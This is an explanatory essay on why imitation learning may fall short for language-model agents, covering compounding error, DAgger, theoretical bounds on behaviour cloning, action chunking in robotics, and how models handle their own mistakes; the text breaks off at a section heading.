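# Learning from the results of one's own actions, and what imitating text leaves out

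## Copying actions and learning from their results

Imitation learning trains an artificial agent by example. A person or another system performs a task, a recording captures each action and the situation it responded to, and the agent learns to predict the action from the situation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent learns from the results of its own actions. The agent acts, something scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, start with imitation on a very large scale. Their developers first train them to predict text one small piece at a time, and people wrote much of that text.

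Many of these models now work as agents that search the web, fill in forms and repair software, and each step changes the situation for the next. Some researchers, including the RL pioneer Richard Sutton, argue that imitation is not enough for such work. In their view, a system that has learned only what a person would do next has not learned the effects of its own actions, so it will not reliably correct its own mistakes. That argument combines several ideas that can be true or false separately. It also applies only partly to today's language models, because most are no longer trained only to imitate.

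### A coding agent at work

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. It opens some files, edits one of them, runs the project's tests, and reads that two of the forty failed. It edits the file again, reruns the tests, and stops when the repair looks finished.

The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action in each situation, and here it is a neural network. A *trajectory* is one complete run, including all its situations, actions and observations. The *outcome* of an action is whatever the environment returns afterwards, such as a changed file, an error message, or a pass or fail result. A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome during training, for example 1 if every test passes at the end and 0 otherwise.

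Suppose a programmer had fixed the same bug while software logged every command. That programmer would be the *demonstrator*, or the "expert" in the theoretical literature. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) allow the expert to be any policy, good or bad. Their learner gets the expert's trajectories without rewards and tries to perform nearly as well as the expert on a reward function it never observes.

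Data are *on-policy* when the model in training produced the trajectories, and *off-policy* when they came from another source. For our agent, the programmer's log and the trajectories of a stronger model are both off-policy. This matters because a skilled programmer rarely leaves a file in the half-broken state that a weak agent does, so the log has few examples of recovering from it. In practice the distinction is not always clear-cut. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the developers accepted trajectories from versions of the model up to five updates old and discarded anything older.

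### Why predicting the next token is copying

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a context x and a recorded text a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Training looks for the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible:

log π(a₁ | x) + log π(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log π(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each term is high when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. *Behaviour cloning*, the most basic form of imitation learning, has the same objective in different notation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, write it as a sum of log π(a | s) over recorded pairs of a situation s and the expert's action a. The two objectives match when the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical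 Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, set out this correspondence formally and treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

Suppose the logged programmer deletes a line at step 3, which makes the tests fail at step 6. The term for step 3 contains only the deletion and what came before it, so training raises the probability of the deletion as much as it would have if the tests had passed.

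A text predictor can still learn about results. If the log includes the failed test output, the model learns to predict that text too. But it learns what tends to happen after *other people* act.

Developers can also use results to decide what to copy. The Qwen Team at Alibaba, in its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), had a larger model attempt coding tasks, removed the failed attempts, and trained on the rest. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), gave full weight to trajectories with a confirmed repair, less to those with weaker signs of success, and none to the remainder. Both methods still train the model to imitate, but the results of actions influence the update. If *outcome learning* means any training in which results help to determine the update, then filtered imitation is a weak form of it and RL is the strong form.

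### How developers build current models

*K2-Horizon* describes its training process in unusual detail. The largest model has 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, in the network). During *pretraining*, it learned to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Around 10 trillion of those tokens were synthetic, so even at this stage the model was often imitating text that a person had not written.

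*Mid-training* then continued with the same objective on 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, including recorded agent trajectories. This stage has become common. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason that ordinary pretraining data contain almost no agent interactions.

After that, the team used RL to train five separate copies of the model, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. A verifier scored the attempts in every domain. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model and finished with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which is imitation again, on a selected set of examples.

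Other developers put SFT before RL. The Qwen Team did so for its software engineering specialist, which is very close to our running example. The team assembled about 800,000 coding tasks, each with a program that runs and tests that distinguish the buggy version from the repaired one. In RL the reward depended mainly on whether the agent completed the task, and the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 during training. The team then trained a single model to reproduce what this specialist and several others do, a process called *distillation*. So the released model is in one sense an imitator, but some of the specialists it imitates had learned from the results of their own actions.

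Companies with closed models disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.1 was made, but covers everything after pretraining in one sentence about post-training and fine-tuning. A later part examines the model's behavior in RL environments, so its training evidently included graded attempts.

It would be convenient if one could read the value of each method off the scores at each stage. The published numbers do not cooperate:

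| Agent and test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs bugs (270 held-out issues, Mohsin and colleagues) | 31.9% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| Writes tests that separate buggy from fixed code (*ExecCritic*) | 22.2% | 39.6% | 62.2% |

In both of these projects, RL followed SFT and added more than SFT had. The second row comes from *ExecCritic* (2026), where further imitation was bringing smaller and smaller gains by the time RL began. In *K2-Horizon*, however, the final round of SFT added more than RL. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a live command-line session, the large model passed 37.8% after mid-training, 46.1% after RL and 70.2% after the final round of SFT. Part of the explanation is that the model learned from SFT to wait when the terminal stalls, which is usually the right response. None of the earlier training had included this particular interface,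 and in the SFT demonstrations the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns that followed unchanged output.

I would interpret such training sequences cautiously, because each stage changes the data, the amount of training and the kind of signal all at once.

### Where the feedback goes

People use the word "feedback" for at least three different loops, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion about language models.

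Every language model has one loop, with or without an environment. Each token the model produces becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. If our agent writes the wrong function name at the start of an edit, the rest of the edit continues from the wrong name. Rohatgi and colleagues describe this loop as inherent to the way such models generate text. Because nothing outside the model takes part in the loop, it provides no new information about whether the name was right.

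When the agent runs the tests, the environment's response enters the context. The agent can then read that a test failed because of a missing key and change its edit accordingly. The weights stay fixed throughout, so in a new session the policy is the same as before, and the agent may make the same mistake again.

Feedback of this sort can still help a lot. Mohsin and colleagues tried several procedures, all without changing the model's weights, on the 500 real software issues in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. In the best one, the agent wrote a test that reproduces the bug and ran it on the code with and without the proposed repair. A test that passes on both versions is no evidence that the repair works. This procedure resolved 52.8% of the issues, compared with 46.8% for taking eight samples, and used less than half as many steps. Having the agent repeatedly audit its own patch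 resolved 36.8%, slightly below the 37.8% for a single attempt, and most of the audits changed no code.

The remaining loop changes the weights. RL uses a score for the finished attempt to update the policy, and the updated policy then applies to every later task. The training runs of Mohsin and colleagues contain both kinds of environmental feedback and keep them separate. During an attempt, the agent reads files, command results and the output of tests it wrote itself, but it never sees the hidden reference tests or their results. After the attempt, those results determine the largest part of the reward.

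*K2-Horizon* has the same separation at the level of single tokens. The model reads tool outputs as part of the trajectory, but the RL update adjusts only the probabilities of tokens that the model produced. An agent can therefore go through many test runs in RL without being directly trained to predict what a test run will print.

### What "predicting outcomes" can mean

A *world model* predicts what the agent will observe next, given the situation and an action. For the coding agent, it might predict that the test run will end with a missing-key error after a particular edit. Zhang and colleagues train this ability without any reward. They start from situations in expert demonstrations, have the model propose its own actions, carry them out and record the environment's responses. They train the model to predict these responses with the usual next-token objective, then train it by ordinary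 imitation. On WebShop, a simulated online store, this raised a small model's success rate from 41.8% with imitation alone to 60.2%. Performance improved in all eight environments they tried, though in some by only a few points.

A *value function* predicts how well things will end. In the standard definition, given by Foster and colleagues, V(s) is the total reward that a policy is expected to collect from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a. If the reward is 1 for a working repair and 0 otherwise, the value of a half-finished edit is the probability that the agent will get it working. That probability depends on which agent continues the edit. It could be 0.9 for a strong agent and 0.2 for a weak one, even though the next line of test output is the same for both.

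A *verifier* judges whether a finished attempt is correct. It can be a test suite, a human reviewer or a trained model. *SWE-Critix* (2026) is a model that reads a coding agent's whole trajectory and outputs yes or no. In training, it receives a reward of +1 when its output matches the real test results and −1 when it does not. Its accuracy on the three subsets of its test data was 62%, 78% and 82%. Some systems act as verifiers by forecasting what execution would return. *RM -RF* (2026) predicts, without running any code, whether a proposed unit test will compile and run, and whether it will improve the test suite.

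These abilities can't replace one another. A perfect world model could predict the error message without determining whether the error matters, and a perfect verifier could reject a repair without suggesting what to try next. Verifiers are also often far from perfect, especially when the agent supplies its own. In the experiments of Mohsin and colleagues, only 26.8% of the repairs that passed the agent's own tests were correct before RL, and 41.7% were correct after it.

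### The claim in separate parts

With these distinctions in place, "imitation is not enough for an agent" turns into at least five claims:

- An agent needs training data from the situations that its own actions lead to. Without such data, early mistakes take it into unfamiliar territory where it makes more of them. The name for this growth in the error rate is *compounding error*.
- An agent must treat its actions as its own choices. A programmer who skips the tests may know that they passed a minute ago. An agent that skips them has no such knowledge, and should not conclude from its own skipping that the code works. An action that the agent sets itself is an *intervention*, and it carries no evidence about the hidden causes that would have guided a demonstrator.
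- An agent needs to predict what will follow from an action, as well as which action a person would take.
- An agent needs graded attempts. Something has to separate good results from bad ones, above all if the agent is to do better than its demonstrators.
- An agent needs *continual learning*, which is lasting improvement in knowledge and skill during use, after the initial training has ended.

One can accept some of these and reject others, because existing training methods combine the ingredients in different ways. In DAgger, for example, the learner acts, and an expert then supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached. The training data therefore covers the learner's own situations, but nobody grades the results of its actions.

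| Training method | What the model learns to predict or produce | In whose situations | What supplies the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining on text | The next token | The writer's | The recorded text |
| SFT on demonstrations | The demonstrator's next action | The demonstrator's | The recorded action |
| DAgger | The expert's next action | The learner's | The expert, on request |
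| World-model training on the learner's actions | The environment's response | The demonstrator's, plus one step by the learner | The environment |
| RL | Actions that lead to high reward | The learner's | A verifier or other source of reward |

The table has no column for two of the five claims. Continual learning is about when training happens, and any of these methods could in principle continue after a model's release. Treating an action as an intervention is about how a model interprets its own past behaviour, which it could get wrong even with data from the right situations.

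## How small copying errors grow over many steps

Robotics researchers worried about compounding error long before language models existed. A car that has learned to steer from recordings of a human driver might turn the wheel slightly wrong and end up closer to the kerb than the driver ever went. The recordings contain no example of steering back from there, so the car may err again, drift further, and eventually leave the road.

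The argument has four premises:

- The imitator copies its demonstrator well, but at some small rate it chooses a wrong action.
- A wrong action can lead to a situation that the demonstrator never met.
- The imitator has no training data from that situation, so it errs more often there.
- Those errors take it further away, and nothing brings it back.

A coding agent could fail in the same way. Say it deletes a function that several other files use. The programmer in the log never did this, so the agent now faces errors unlike anything in its training data. It edits one of the other files in response, and the next test run produces results even further from what it was trained on.

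### A bound that grows with the square of the length

Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell turned this argument into a theorem in 2010. Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits.

As long as the imitator has agreed with the expert at every step so far, it is still in the expert's situations, and ε describes its error rate. The probability that it departs from the expert somewhere in the run is therefore at most ε added up T times, or Tε. After a departure ε tells us nothing, because the imitator may be somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. The expected extra cost is then at most Tε × T:

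J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this bound cannot be improved in general, because in some problems the extra cost grows with the square of T.

The table compares two extreme cases for an imitator that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time (ε = 0.001). In one, the imitator recovers from each error at once. In the other, a single error makes every later step wrong.

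| Steps in the run (T) | Expected errors with immediate recovery | Expected errors if one error spoils the rest | Upper bound T²ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

At 100 steps, runs with no recovery have almost 50 times as many errors as runs with recovery. Doubling the length doubles the errors with recovery and nearly quadruples them without it. The errors are also very unevenly distributed, since about 90% of the 100-step runs with no recovery contain none and the rest average 51 wrong steps each.

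A less extreme example gives almost the same number. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem by Kääriäinen in which one mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake makes them right again. With the same ε and T, his formula gives 4.7 expected errors.

Both imitators in the table would score 99.9% on held-out demonstrations, which is why imitation accuracy can be a poor guide to how an agent will perform. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy controls the robot, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot gets into.

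### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

If the trouble is missing data from the learner's own situations, the obvious remedy is to collect some. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to do this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself and records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action it would have taken there.
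4. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, then returns to step 2.

After the last round, one keeps the policy that performs best in validation. The expert can share control during the early rounds, since a bad first policy may mostly reach situations that a better one never would. In practice, the version without shared control often worked best.

The team tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space that a kart can fall off. A human supplied the steering for the learner to imitate. With ordinary imitation, more laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and contained little about recovering. With DAgger, the learner got one lap of new data per round, and after 15 rounds it never fell off.

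Their experiment with Super Mario Bros. shows the effect of missing data even more clearly. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitator sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed stuck there, because no demonstration showed what to do from that position. With DAgger, the imitator also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then labelled those positions and the imitator learned to get out.

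DAgger has a better guarantee than plain imitation, on one condition. Suppose the learner takes one wrong action and the expert immediately takes over for the rest of the run. Let u be the largest extra cost that this single action can cause. Now compare a run in which the expert takes over after step t with one in which it takes over a step later. The two can differ only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that extra step, and then by at most u. Adding up these differences over the whole run gives

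J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where ε is now the error rate in the *learner's* situations. That is the quantity DAgger tries to make small, and it needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT to do so.

The condition is *recoverability*, meaning that u stays small however long the task is. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the new bound grows only in proportion to T. For the coding agent, a bad edit under version control has a small u, because a competent programmer would revert it. Deleting the only copy of a database has a very large u. When u is as large as T, the new bound is no better than T²ε.

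DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training and can say what to do in odd situations the expert didn't create. Because it works without a reward, its success is evidence that an agent benefits from data about its own situations, but not that it needs to learn from outcomes.

### Cloning without a penalty for length

For over a decade, many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that plain imitation is inherently bad at long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that this does not follow. They studied behaviour cloning with the *log loss*, the same objective that language models use in pretraining. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

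J(expert) − J(imitator) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

In this formula, J is expected total reward, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The formula does not include the length of the task. If the coding agent earns 1 for a working repair and 0 otherwise, then R = 1 whether the repair takes 50 turns or 130.

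The earlier analysis estimated the error rate per step and multiplied it by the number of steps. This proof instead uses the probability that a whole run contains any disagreement between the imitator and the expert. That probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because their runs are identical up to the first disagreement. One can therefore estimate it from the expert's runs alone, without considering what happens after the imitator goes wrong.

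This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which holds ε fixed as tasks get longer. A policy with 99.9% accuracy per step departs from the expert in about 10% of 100-step runs but in 63% of 1,000-step runs. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, and if the same weights choose the action at every step, all the examples help to train them.

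Two of the conditions matter here. The set of available policies must contain the expert (*realizability*), and the policy must share its parameters across steps, as language models do. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with the number of steps and the penalty returns. In that case, DAgger can still have an advantage.

The loss also depends on the size of the reward. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to length, which matches the best guarantee for DAgger. Foster and colleagues proved that no imitation method, with or without access to the expert during training, can improve on this for all sets of policies, even when every mistake is easy to recover from. Experts that act partly at random are harder to imitate. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length,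 even for learners that can query the expert during training. With a single bounded reward for the run, the error still does not grow with length, but it falls more slowly as demonstrations are added than it does with a deterministic expert.

The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In Walker2d, a simulation in which a stick figure learns to walk, the team varied the length of the task from 50 to 500 steps, and the gap between imitator and expert stayed about the same. In the Atari game Beamrider, the gap shrank slightly, perhaps because each longer demonstration contained more examples.

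In the text experiment, where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the gap did grow with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself becoming harder, so that representing the expert takes a more complex network. The size of the expert's weights also grew with length, but this is only indirect evidence for their explanation.

In the walking, Atari and bracket experiments, the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. That was the right way to test the theorem, but real imitators seldom have this advantage. In the DAgger experiments, for instance, the learners were linear models, one trained to copy a human and the other to copy a planner that could read the game's internal state.

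Foster and colleagues still find that access to the expert can help. They constructed a problem in which the expert's first move is very complicated but correcting a wrong first move is easy. A pure imitator needs many demonstrations to learn the first move, while a DAgger learner can get it wrong and learn the correction after a few runs. The task is only two steps long, so this advantage does not come from its length.

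### Imperfect students and careless teachers

Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when an exact copy is impossible, as is usual for language models. No network of limited size can represent exactly how people write everything on the internet, and a small model cannot fully represent a large one it learns from.

Next-token training may fail to find a good model that the network could represent. Suppose the best such model has a squared distance of 0.001 from the true distribution, using a standard distance between probability distributions over whole sequences. Training may return a model whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to the sequence length H. In the worst case, where some models give zero probability to things that do occur, the factor has no upper limit.

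The team reduced the worst case to a factor of roughly H by smoothing the objective. But they also proved that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token or step has a worst-case factor of at least this order. The proof covers the objectives used in online methods such as DAgger, so training on situations the learner itself reaches does not remove the limit.

The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the growth. An estimator that compares whole distributions would keep the factor constant, but it is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, assuming a standard conjecture from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can eliminate the growth for a simplified kind of language model. Part of the problem is therefore computational, and more demonstrations would not solve that part.

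The expert may also be unreliable. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert that takes a corrupted action with probability η at each step. The goal is for the learner to do as well as the expert would without these slips. If the learner has only recordings, the number it needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is again the length. With slips at 1% of steps, this factor is about 2.8 for 100 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000 steps. Long runs without a slip become very rare, so the recordings contain little about how a clean run continues.

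If the learner can instead ask the same unreliable expert what to do in the situations the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only as a power of the run's length. The expert still gives some wrong answers, but its mistakes no longer determine which situations come up during the run.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on small language models that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. With a perfect expert, the models learned fastest by ordinary imitation. The team then gave the expert a 20% chance of a first error at each token and made everything after that error random. The models now learned nothing from more than a million interactions with ordinary imitation, and nothing with the standard forms of on-policy distillation, a descendant of DAgger for language models. Only the team's own variant worked, and it produced perfect accuracy. In that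 variant, the model always writes its most probable token while generating practice runs, as it would in the final test. Success therefore depended on how the model behaved while collecting data, as well as on collecting the data in situations the model itself reached.

A second test used school mathematics problems and a student model about a quarter the size of its teacher. All the methods that used the student's own attempts beat ordinary imitation, even with the teacher at its normal setting. This might be because the student was too small to copy its teacher exactly. The theorem about unreliable experts does not explain the result.

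### When actions are continuous

A coding agent chooses from a finite set of tokens, so it can match the expert's choice exactly. But a robot's motor setting is a real number, and an imitator will nearly always miss the expert's setting slightly. The probability of a disagreement in a run is then close to 1, so the argument of Foster and colleagues no longer helps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the physical system is *stable*, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away by itself. The result applies to imitators that are also smooth and respond only to the current state.

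The proof uses two systems, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell them apart reliably. Each system has its own expert, and the behaviour that keeps one system steady would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. Whatever policy the learner chooses, its reactions amplify small deviations in at least one of the systems. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies did.

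The result applies to every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including RL on recorded data, so adding rewards to a fixed set of recordings would not remove the problem. The proof depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. A learner that knew this could in principle avoid the exponential growth, though perhaps only with a great deal of computation. This gives some support to the claim that an agent needs to know what its actions do, which is separate from the claim that it needs graded attempts.

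One way around the result that needs neither is *action chunking*, in which a robot looks once, predicts a short sequence of actions, and carries out some or all of them before it looks again. Nearly all recent large robot policies do this. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without control. The policy cannot amplify its own small errors during a chunk because it does not react to them until the chunk ends.

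Chunking does not stop errors from growing in a system that needs constant correction, such as a pole balanced on end. When the effect of a small push grows by itself, no method that learns only from ordinary recordings of the expert can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. For these systems, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues recommend *noise injection*, which adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions during demonstrations so that the recordings include slight deviations and the expert's responses to them. They proved that this prevents exponential growth if the expert can recover from small disturbances. The expert does not have to watch the learner or label its mistakes.

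In a simulation of a running cheetah, injecting sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. In a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, which suffered because the learner's early runs were so poor. Random errors hurt performance in Sriraman and colleagues' experiments because the learner copied the errors themselves, whereas with noise injection it copies the expert's recoveries from them.

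Chunking may also work for other reasons, and a common explanation is that it shortens the task. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the reasoning that a robot carrying out more actions per decision makes fewer decisions, so errors have fewer chances to build up. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this idea with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step based on an observation from several steps earlier. Delayed policies make as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so delay should not help if chunking works only by shortening the task.

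| Simulated tasks | Latest observation | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libero-90 (90 household-type tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, a robot acting on old information succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 68.9% for one acting on the latest observation.

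One possible reason is that deviations grow more slowly when the policy reacts to new observations less often. Suppose a deviation in the robot's position carries over to the next step, and the policy's reaction adds an equally large one. The total then doubles at every step and grows about a millionfold in 20 steps. If the policy instead takes in a new observation only every 10 steps, it adds the deviation it last observed once per step. The total then grows by a factor of at most 11 over 10 steps, or 121 over 20. Lazzati and colleagues proved that chunks and delays have the same worst-case growth rate. An older observation looks more like the training data because the robot had drifted less at that point.

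Slower error growth explains only part of the improvement from chunking. Human demonstrators often pause, for example after gripping a drawer handle and before pulling. A policy given only the current image cannot determine how long the pause has lasted, but one with a delay can learn when to move. On the Tool Hang task, a fixed delay recovered only about half the benefit of chunking. Randomizing the delay at each step recovered most of the rest, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to the robustness gained by combining several different predictors.

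None of these policies learned from a reward or from their own attempts. Their results show that changing what the imitator sees or what the demonstrations contain can greatly reduce compounding error. More feedback during a run does not automatically help, because a policy that has never learned what to do after its own mistakes may do better with less frequent feedback about them.

### The exponential argument against language models

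The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun has made a simpler and more pessimistic argument about language models. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. According to LeCun's slides, as reported in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors". If e is 0.001, that probability is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000, and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000.

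Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write the same formula as pᵗ, where p is the accuracy of a single step and t is the number of steps. They state its two assumptions explicitly. The first is that accuracy is the same at every step and errors at different steps are independent. The second is that the model never corrects itself, so a single error makes the run fail.

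Even under these assumptions, the formula can support optimism about better models. Sinha and colleagues solve it for the length at which a model succeeds with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate. At 0.999 it can manage 693 steps, and at 0.9999 about 6,900. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Success still falls exponentially with length for any given model, but a better model can make the decline negligible over the length of a particular task.

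The error-compounding argument depends more on the assumption of no self-correction, which makes every mistake irrecoverable, in the terms of Ross and colleagues. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and says the open question is whether real systems that check their work behave this way.

An agent that can recover from most of its errors can stay reliable over long tasks. Suppose it goes wrong at 0.1% of steps but, when off track, has a 10% chance per step of getting back. In the long run it will be on track about 99% of the time, however long the task. If one error in a hundred is permanent, its chance of staying recoverable falls exponentially with the number of steps, but only at the rate of the permanent errors. After 10,000 steps it has about a 90% chance of having avoided them all, whereas under LeCun's formula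 its chance of success would be almost zero.

What counts as an error also depends on the task. In a proof that a reader will check line by line, one false step may invalidate the whole proof. A coding agent can make a faulty edit, see a test fail and replace the edit without making the finished repair any worse. Irreversible steps, such as sending an email or deleting data, are usually a small part of such a job.

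LeCun directs the argument at models that write one token at a time, however they were trained. This includes models trained with RL, whose chance of success would also fall as pᵗ if they never corrected themselves. Feedback in training can raise the accuracy of each step or teach the model to recover, and so can demonstrations that include recoveries. Sinha and colleagues found that actual language models depart from both assumptions. They may correct some of their mistakes, which raises their chance of success, but their accuracy per step also falls as the run goes on, which lowers it.

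## How language models handle their own mistakes

*Self-correction* means that a model turns a wrong answer or action of its own into a right one during the same run, with no change to its weights. For a coding agent, it has three parts:

- *Noticing* that something is wrong. The agent reads that two tests failed, or rereads its edit and finds a slip.
- *Locating* the error. The agent works out that its change to one function caused both failures.
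- *Changing course*. The agent tries a different repair instead of submitting the same one again.

A model can manage one part of handling a mistake and fail at another. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* that smaller models often repeat the same invalid call after a tool call fails, even though the error message has made the problem clear.

Models find it much harder to correct their mistakes without outside feedback, such as an error message. This is called *intrinsic* self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, solve competition mathematics problems. They then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version, whether or not the first answer was right. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The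 model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%, so useful self-correction also requires leaving right answers alone.

### What the training text leaves out

In pretraining, the model predicts each token from the recorded text that precedes it, even where it would have written something else. Suppose a text contains "17 + 13 = 30, and half of that is 15", and the model would have put 31 after the equals sign. Training makes 30 more likely there, but the model predicts the rest of the sentence with the correct 30 in place, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own 31.

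This procedure, called *teacher forcing*, makes training fast because the network can process all positions of a recorded text in one pass, whereas generating a text takes one pass per token.

In training, a language model predicts each token from recorded text, but in use it predicts from tokens it has generated itself. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*, and it is the text version of the gap in training data that DAgger was designed to fill. Sinha and colleagues recount that Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and co-workers proposed RL as a remedy as early as 2015, because RL trains a model on text it has produced itself, including its mistakes.

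A second gap is that published text rarely contains a mistake followed by its correction, because people who spot an error in an article delete it, as Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models*. Where a mistake does survive, the rest of the text usually carries on as if it were right, and a model that imitates such text well would do the same.

### Errors that lead to more errors

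Sinha and colleagues tested how a model's past errors affect its later work. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. When the team tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers separately, the models did both almost perfectly for long stretches, but keeping track of the total was harder.

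The accuracy of individual turns also declined as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous answer, even if that answer was wrong, so the decline was not simply the result of one wrong total making all later totals wrong.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

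Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. The largest ones tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the team added errors. One possible reason is that language models pick up patterns from their context. This is useful when the context contains worked examples, but when the history is full of wrong sums, the most likely continuation is another wrong sum.

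*Thinking models* did not show the effect. Their developers train them, usually with RL, to reason at length in writing before each answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one.

Asking models to check their earlier answers was less successful. It helped Google's Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy then collapsed. Showing ordinary models only the most recent turns worked much better. Dropping earlier turns is easy in a task where only the last total matters, but a coding agent may need something it read 80 steps ago.

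Similar failures seem to occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for cases where the agent kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. These figures are rough because it is often debatable which step in such a run was wrong.

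### When an old error persists

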